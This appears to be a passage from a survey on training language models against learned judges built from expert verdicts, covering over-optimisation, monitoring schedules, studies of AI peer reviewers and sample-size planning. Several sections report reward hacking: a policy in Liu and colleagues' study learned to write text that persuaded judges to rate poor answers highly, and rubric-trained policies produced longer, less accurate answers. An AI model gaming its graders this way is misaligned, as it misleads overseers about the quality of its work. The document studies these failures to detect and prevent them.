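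For plans, the modest budget was 3,000 assessments at the start and 1,500 more after every 250 steps. For stories, recovering the whole gain took 20,000 at the start and 10,000 at each update. Rubrics needed fewer assessments, about 3,000 in all, but they stopped helping after the first update. Giving the judge five worked examples helped little. Some sets of examples made it agree closely with the expert at first, but the policy exploited those judges faster than it exploited judges given rubrics.

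Ye and Benton trained one judge on the expert's scores alone. Although this judge had the larger budget, the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps of every update. A judge trained on the written feedback with the scores removed did as well as one trained on both. An archive of referees' reports or editors' letters could therefore be useful for training a judge even if it contains no marks, but a list of decisions alone is less promising.

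The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the expert's reasons, though. The scores-only judge produced a number directly, while the others wrote an assessment before scoring, which may explain some of their advantage.

The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only two tasks and one or two runs of each method. Human editors disagree more, so they would probably need to supply more assessments.

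### What a frozen record cannot supply

Every assessment in these experiments, including the first 3,000, was of the policy's own outputs rather than an archive of human work. Nobody has yet shown how many of those 3,000 an archive could replace, which is what a magazine or funder would most want to know.

An archive of critiques can't replace expert assessments collected later in training. Ye and Benton found that the correlation between judge and expert fell during training, faster for judges that were easier to exploit. Fresh assessments raised it again because they covered the policy's latest behavior. *POLARIS* (2026), a method for training small models to write long stories, avoids trained reward models partly for this reason. Revising rubrics between rounds of training, as Li and colleagues did, is another way to keep up with a changing policy.

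A formula from Gao and colleagues suggests why several small updates can help more than one large collection at the start. If a trainer splits the optimisation into k equal rounds and retrains the judge before each, the gain rises by β × d × log k. If the formula held exactly, four rounds would quadruple the largest possible gain. That is implausible, and Gao and colleagues say the formula must fail beyond some number of rounds. In the rubric results, the first update helped and the later ones didn't, which shows one way this can happen.

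A trainer also can't use a frozen record of verdicts to decide when to stop. The judge's accuracy on old stories held back for testing will be the same at step 1,000 as at step 1, because neither the judge nor the stories have changed. Trainers need new verdicts on new outputs to find out whether the judge has stopped working.

### Stronger judges

Developers can also use a better judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same policy on medical questions with a weak judge and with a strong one, and had three leading models regrade the answers against the same rubrics. At each check, they took the criteria that the training judge newly marked as met and measured the share that all three graders rejected. That share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong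 one.

Even training against the strong judge didn't produce better answers overall. The three graders preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete but also longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Professional reviews could help here, since referees spend much of their time listing faults.

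Liu and colleagues tested whether a judge is harder to exploit if it reasons at length before scoring. They used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha on a fixed test set.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold standard | Gold score of policies trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 0.878 | Fell late in training |
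| The same with rubrics | 0.897 | Fell late in training |
| 8 billion, reasoning, never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 0.860 | Fell late in training |
| 4 billion, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 0.859 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 0.893 | Kept rising |

The judge with the highest agreement failed, while the one with the lowest seemed to succeed. Agreement on a fixed test set is therefore a poor predictor of how well a judge will work in training, even when differences in the judges' design matter a great deal.

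When Liu and colleagues read the outputs of one of the apparently successful policies, they found that it had learned to write text that persuaded judges to give poor answers high marks. This worked on the small judge, on gpt-oss-120b, and on GPT-4.1 in a separate benchmark, where the policy beat a much stronger model in about 90% of creative writing comparisons. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against it did not help. Adding a second judge gave no protection in this case, even when the judge came from another developer. A person who read a few of the outputs would have seen the problem at once.

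### When to stop and when to buy judgments

Several warning signs are easy to log, and length is the easiest. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, medical answers grew longer and contained more false claims as training went on. *POLARIS* added a correction after finding that shorter stories could get inflated scores because they had fewer sentences in which the judge could find faults. A trainer should therefore investigate any steady increase or decrease in length.

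Another sign is that the policy's outputs become more alike. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) argues that training on a single score tends to make a policy's outputs less varied, whichever common algorithm the developer uses. When Ye and Benton trained for too long, their policy collapsed into a narrow range of outputs, even though they were training directly on the expert's scores. In stories, counting repeated openings, character names and plots across topics would reveal this, whereas editors reading one story at a time might not notice it.

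The correlation between judge and expert is more informative but takes more work to measure. It should be measured among outputs on the same topic, because GRPO compares those. Ye and Benton needed around 1,000 assessed outputs to measure it cleanly, and a positive correlation did not guarantee that training would help. A sudden jump in scores also deserves attention. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, apparently when the policy learned to exploit the judges.

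These findings suggest the following procedure for a trainer with a judge built from the record and a few editors:

1. Before training, have the editors compare pairs of the policy's own highest-scoring outputs. If the judge can't match their choices better than chance, collect written assessments of such outputs and retrain it first.
2. Save a copy of the policy every 50 steps, and log length, sameness and the judge's average score.
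3. Every 20 steps, score the same set of test outputs with the training judge and with a stronger model from another developer, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does. A constant gap between the two may only mean that one is more generous. Pause if the training judge's scores keep rising while the other model's level off or fall.
4. Every 100 steps or so, and whenever a warning sign appears, have the editors score about 100 new outputs without knowing which version of the policy wrote them. If their scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a fall of three points between two checks is about twice the standard error.
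5. If the editors' average falls, return to the last good copy, since Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse. Buy written assessments of that copy's outputs, retrain the judge on them, and continue.
6. Stop for good when a new round of assessments no longer leads to higher scores from the editors, even if the judge's scores are still rising.

When editors have too little time for step 4, trainers can use a signal from Mahmoud and colleagues that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how much less probable those answers would be if it had not seen the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without being shown it. In all four of their main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three leading models scored the policy highest. This signal can help a trainer decide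 when to call in the editors, but it can't reveal a fault that the rubric leaves out.

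## Checking whether the trained model improved

After training, it is hard to tell whether the policy's work is better or just closer to its graders' tastes. If a magazine's editors favor ornate prose, a policy trained on their verdicts may learn to write it. If the same editors then compare the policy's new stories with its old ones, they will prefer the new ones whether or not the stories have improved. Hiding where the stories came from doesn't help, because the editors are biased towards the ornate prose itself.

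A test can only reveal errors in the reward that the test's grader doesn't also make. The table lists the available tests from least to most independent of the reward.

| Test | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Past verdicts held back from training | The judge, on human work | Every bias in the record |
| Verdicts given after the judge was trained | The judge, on newer human work | Biases that haven't changed |
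| A different judge model | The policy's outputs | Preferences that language models share |
| Blind experts from outside the record | The policy's outputs | Tastes that those experts share with the record, and faults that don't show on the page |
| Real outcomes | What happens when someone uses the output | Little, if the verdict didn't help cause the outcome |

Testing the policy requires judging its own outputs, so verdicts on human work, old or new, can't test it. A different judge model can score those outputs, but it may share some errors with the first, as may the second grader that Ryu and colleagues used.

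### Carrying out the ideas

The most independent check of a research idea is to carry it out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited researchers to do this for ideas about prompting language models. Experts had written some, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the others. Reviewers in an earlier study had already scored the proposals.

Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea from one of them, without knowing its source. They could change details of the experiments but not the central method. Forty-three people finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas, and they spent an average of 103 hours on the work. Each submitted code and a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, wrote 181 reviews. All scores are out of 10.

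| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas at first scored clearly higher than the human ideas on every measure, but they lost that entire lead. Their overall score fell by 1.98 points, compared with 0.63 for the human ideas, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The human ideas finished ahead on all four measures, but with only 43 projects, those leads could be due to chance.

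Poor execution probably doesn't explain the drop. Reviewers rated the two groups of projects about equally for code quality and for how faithfully they followed the original idea. However, people working on AI ideas spent 94 hours on average, compared with 113 for those working on human ideas, which may have lowered the AI ideas' scores.

The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. When they read only a proposal, they often assumed that the method would work, and they were impressed by ambitious plans. One AI idea proposed having native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used an automatic judge instead, and a later reviewer complained that no people had checked the results. Researchers made this change to six AI ideas in total and to no human ideas, though leaving those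 six out didn't change the conclusions.

A policy rewarded for its proposals can exploit both habits by promising an expensive experiment and a striking result, since nobody has to run the experiment. Tong and colleagues' Scientific Thinker could do this because it writes only titles and abstracts. In the study by Si and colleagues, most scores given before execution correlated only weakly with those given afterwards, and excitement scores for AI ideas correlated negatively.

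The study covered one narrow kind of research and a model from 2024, so the gap may be smaller for current models. The final scores were still reviewers' opinions, although the reviewers now had experimental results to consider.

Tests like this are expensive. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, about 4,400 hours of work plus completion bonuses cost roughly $114,000, before computing costs and reviewers' fees. Coding agents have improved greatly since then and could now do much of this work in fields where experiments run on a computer. Si and colleagues also suggest training a model on past experimental results to predict whether an idea will work, and using its predictions as a reward. This model would learn from results instead of opinions, but researchers seldom publish ideas that failed, so its training data would again lack most of the failures.

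### Assessing one criticism at a time

If a policy writes reviews, experts can check each of its claims. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature-family journals. The criticisms came from the journals' referees and from agents based on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The agents worked from a pre-review version of the manuscript, along with any supplementary files and code, and could make at most five criticisms per paper.

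A scientist from the relevant subfield decided whether each criticism was correct. If it was, the scientist rated its significance from 0 to 2 and, unless the criticism was trivial, decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. A criticism with the best rating on all three counted as fully positive. The scientists also picked the best and worst human review of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
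|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers made more false criticisms than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more often important. GPT-5.2's lead in the last column is unlikely to be due to chance, but the other two models' leads could be.

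However, these percentages favour short reviews. Kim and colleagues' totals work out to about 5.0 fully positive criticisms in the best human review and 2.4 in GPT-5.2's. Much of that difference comes from the limit of five, but an author would still get more good advice from the human. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's at least as good as the best human's 48.6% of the time. They apparently knew which reviews were machine-written, since the survey asked them about the AI reviewers.

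Even specialists often disagreed about individual criticisms. Two scientists independently assessed 908 criticisms and agreed on whether each was correct 85.8% of the time. But they considered most of them correct, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28. Kappa was 0.31 for how significant a criticism was, close to the NeurIPS committees' figure for whole papers. All 82 papers were eventually published, so the study can't show whether an AI reviewer would recognise a paper that should be rejected.

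### When experts prefer the machine's critique

King and Worthington compared AI reviews with human ones written under unusually good conditions. They used 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to give academics detailed feedback on a paper before they submit it to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the human review they received as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts, and GPT-5.5 compared its reviews with the 134 human ones.

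GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in 132 of the 134 pairs. In the other two, its choice depended on the order it saw the reviews in, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, notes that the AI reviews kept their advantage when the reviews were of similar length and when the researchers rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. Three former journal editors compared ten pairs each without knowing that AI had written one review in each pair. They chose the AI review 26 times out of 30.

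If the 30 choices are independent, the editors' true rate of preference could be anywhere from about 70% to 95%. This is a clear majority, but it reflects the tastes of only three people, who hadn't read the manuscripts. In *Is AI review better than human review?*, Heng Li (2026) objects that editors who haven't read a manuscript can't judge a review's scientific depth, and that AI judges tend to judge alike. In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, Erz (2026) adds that a language model produced the categories used to compare the reviews, and that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects.

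*AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports a check that partly answers the objection about manuscripts. When GPT-5.5 had the full paper, it still chose the AI review in at least 132 pairs. But the editors, who were asked because they were independent of the AI, did not receive the manuscripts.

King and Worthington also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. They counted 57 errors in 1,039 assessments of AI claims (5.5%) and 152 in 956 assessments of human claims (15.9%). This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, who found that AI reviewers made more errors than the best human. But the two studies used different models and fields, and the best of several referees is harder to beat than a typical one. The definition of an error may matter as much. King and Worthington counted a claim as wrong if the manuscript contained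 evidence against it. A reviewer who misunderstands a subfield's accepted methods can make a false criticism that nothing in the manuscript contradicts, and Kim and colleagues found such misunderstandings to be one of the AI reviewers' main weaknesses.

Authors have mixed opinions of AI reviews. Heng Li cites a 2026 study in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. Authors at AAAI-26 preferred AI reviews on more criteria than they preferred human ones, but said the AI reviews' main faults were weak judgment of the big picture, nitpicking and wordiness.

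If the editors' preference is sound, human reviews are no longer a good target for training. Expert judgment would still be useful, because the preference for the AI reviews is itself an expert judgment. People can often recognise a criticism that is better than one they would have written. Experts would shift some of their time from writing example answers to choosing between answers.

Expert comparisons can show whether the model improved only while the experts can tell which answer is better. An editor who hasn't read a paper can judge whether a review of it sounds thorough, but not whether it is right. If AI reviews win nearly every comparison of this kind, the comparisons also no longer show whether a new model is better, because it would win whether it was more accurate or merely more persuasive.

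Checking claims one at a time is slower but less vulnerable to persuasion. An even better test would randomly assign authors human or AI reviews, then have experts compare the revised papers without knowing which kind each author had received. King and Worthington did not measure whether either kind of review led to better papers, or test whether AI can help editors decide what to publish. Turner thinks an accountable person should keep making that decision because it depends on what a field ought to read.

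### Loss of diversity

Blind comparisons of one pair of outputs at a time can't show whether a policy's outputs have become more alike. A policy could win most of its comparisons and still be a poor source of ideas for a funder or a magazine, because both need many different ideas.

Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper and counted the pairs that made the same point. Two AI reviewers made the same point in 21% of pairs, compared with 3% for two humans. Part of this gap arises because the AI reviews were shorter, so each match was a larger share of the possible pairs.

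The coverage figures are easier to interpret. One AI reviewer raised 26.9% of the human referees' criticisms, and three together raised 46.3%. If each had an independent 26.9% chance of raising any given criticism, two would have covered 47% and three 61%. The three AI reviewers therefore covered about as much as two independent ones would have. This calculation somewhat exaggerates the loss from overlap, because even independent reviewers would tend to find the same easy criticisms.

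The three AI reviewers commented on the parts of the paper addressed by 83.0% of the human criticisms, but often made different points about them. About 26% of the AI criticisms matched nothing a human had raised, and most of those were correct. A panel of both humans and models would therefore find more than a panel of either alone.

Human reviewers can lose their independence too. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* points out that two reviewers who read the same AI assessment may repeat its mistakes and overlook the same problems, and suggests giving the assessment to only one of them. For the same reason, editors who test a policy shouldn't see the judge's scores first.

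*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the distribution of a model's research ideas with the distribution in human papers, instead of rating ideas one by one. A trainer can do something similar on a small scale by having the policy write four outputs on each of 50 topics, before and after training, and having readers mark which outputs on the same topic share a central idea. If s is the share of same-topic pairs with the same idea, 1/s is roughly the number of equally common ideas that would produce that much repetition. If s rises from 10% to 40%, the policy has gone from about ten ideas per topic to 2.5, even if its average score has improved.

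### How many comparisons a test needs

Suppose a trainer wants to know whether editors prefer a policy's new stories to those it wrote before training. If training did nothing, the new stories would win 50% of the time, and the trainer would like to detect a true win rate of 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of p, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of pairs needed is

(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

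This gives 194 pairs for a win rate of 60%, 47 for 70%, and about 780 for 55%. With 30 pairs, as in the Harvard editors' test, a trainer would have less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a 60% win rate.

The formula assumes that every judgment is independent, but an editor who likes the policy's new style will tend to choose it repeatedly. If each editor judges m pairs and the correlation between one editor's choices is ρ, the trainer has to multiply the number of judgments by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With an invented but plausible ρ of 0.05, the numbers are:

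| Pairs per editor | Judgments needed | Editors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 194 |
| 10 | 282 | 29 |
| 40 | 573 | 15 |

Using 29 editors for ten pairs each is a reasonable compromise. With stories of 1,000 words, each editor has to read 20,000 words, which takes about an hour and a half. The plan would then be:

1. Recruit editors who did not contribute to the record, ideally from several countries or literary traditions.
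2. Choose 290 topics that the policy did not see in training. For each one, take one story from before training and one from after it, without letting the judge select them.
3. Keep the two stories similar in length, since padding alone can raise experts' ratings, and show them in random order.
4. Decide in advance what counts as success. With these numbers, the new stories have to win at least 166 of the 290 comparisons.

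Individual editors' judgments are noisy, so a 60% win rate can understate the improvement. If one editor agrees with the majority of editors on only 70% of pairs, a 60% win rate means that most editors would prefer the new story in about 75% of pairs.

Testing whether the policy has learned the original editors' particular tastes requires a larger sample. Suppose editors from the magazine that supplied the record prefer the new stories 65% of the time, and outsiders prefer them 55% of the time. Detecting that difference would take about 380 independent judgments from each group. A trainer who can use only one group should choose the outsiders, because the magazine's own editors may share the bias the test is meant to find.

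### Matching the evidence to the use

A judge that fails as a reward may still be useful for an easier task. For example, a magazine could use it to decide which submissions its editors read first. The judge would only have to rank those submissions, and no model would be trained against its scores in a way that exploits its mistakes, although authors might eventually learn to write for it.

The main danger of a filter is that it discards good work before anyone reads it, so editors should read a random sample of its rejects. If it rejects 1,000 stories and the editors find nothing worth publishing in a sample of 100, up to about 3% of the rejects, or 30 stories, could still be good. A trainer could also take only the criteria from the record and have people or another model apply them.

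| Use | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Reward for training a policy | Outside experts prefer the trained policy's work in a blind test large enough to detect the gain. The gain isn't due to length, and the outputs haven't become much more alike. For research ideas, the advantage survives when people carry out a sample of them. |
| Filter for human attention | The judge predicts later verdicts on new human submissions better than the existing way of sorting them. Editors find few good works in random samples of what it rejects, including unusual works and those by unknown authors. |
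| Source of criteria | A different judge or new experts, applying the criteria to works that nobody used in writing them, choose the better work more often than they do without them. Editors from outside the record accept the criteria as reasons to prefer a work. |
| No use | Independent experts agree no better than chance on the record's works, or the judge's accuracy disappears once topic, length and prestige are matched. |
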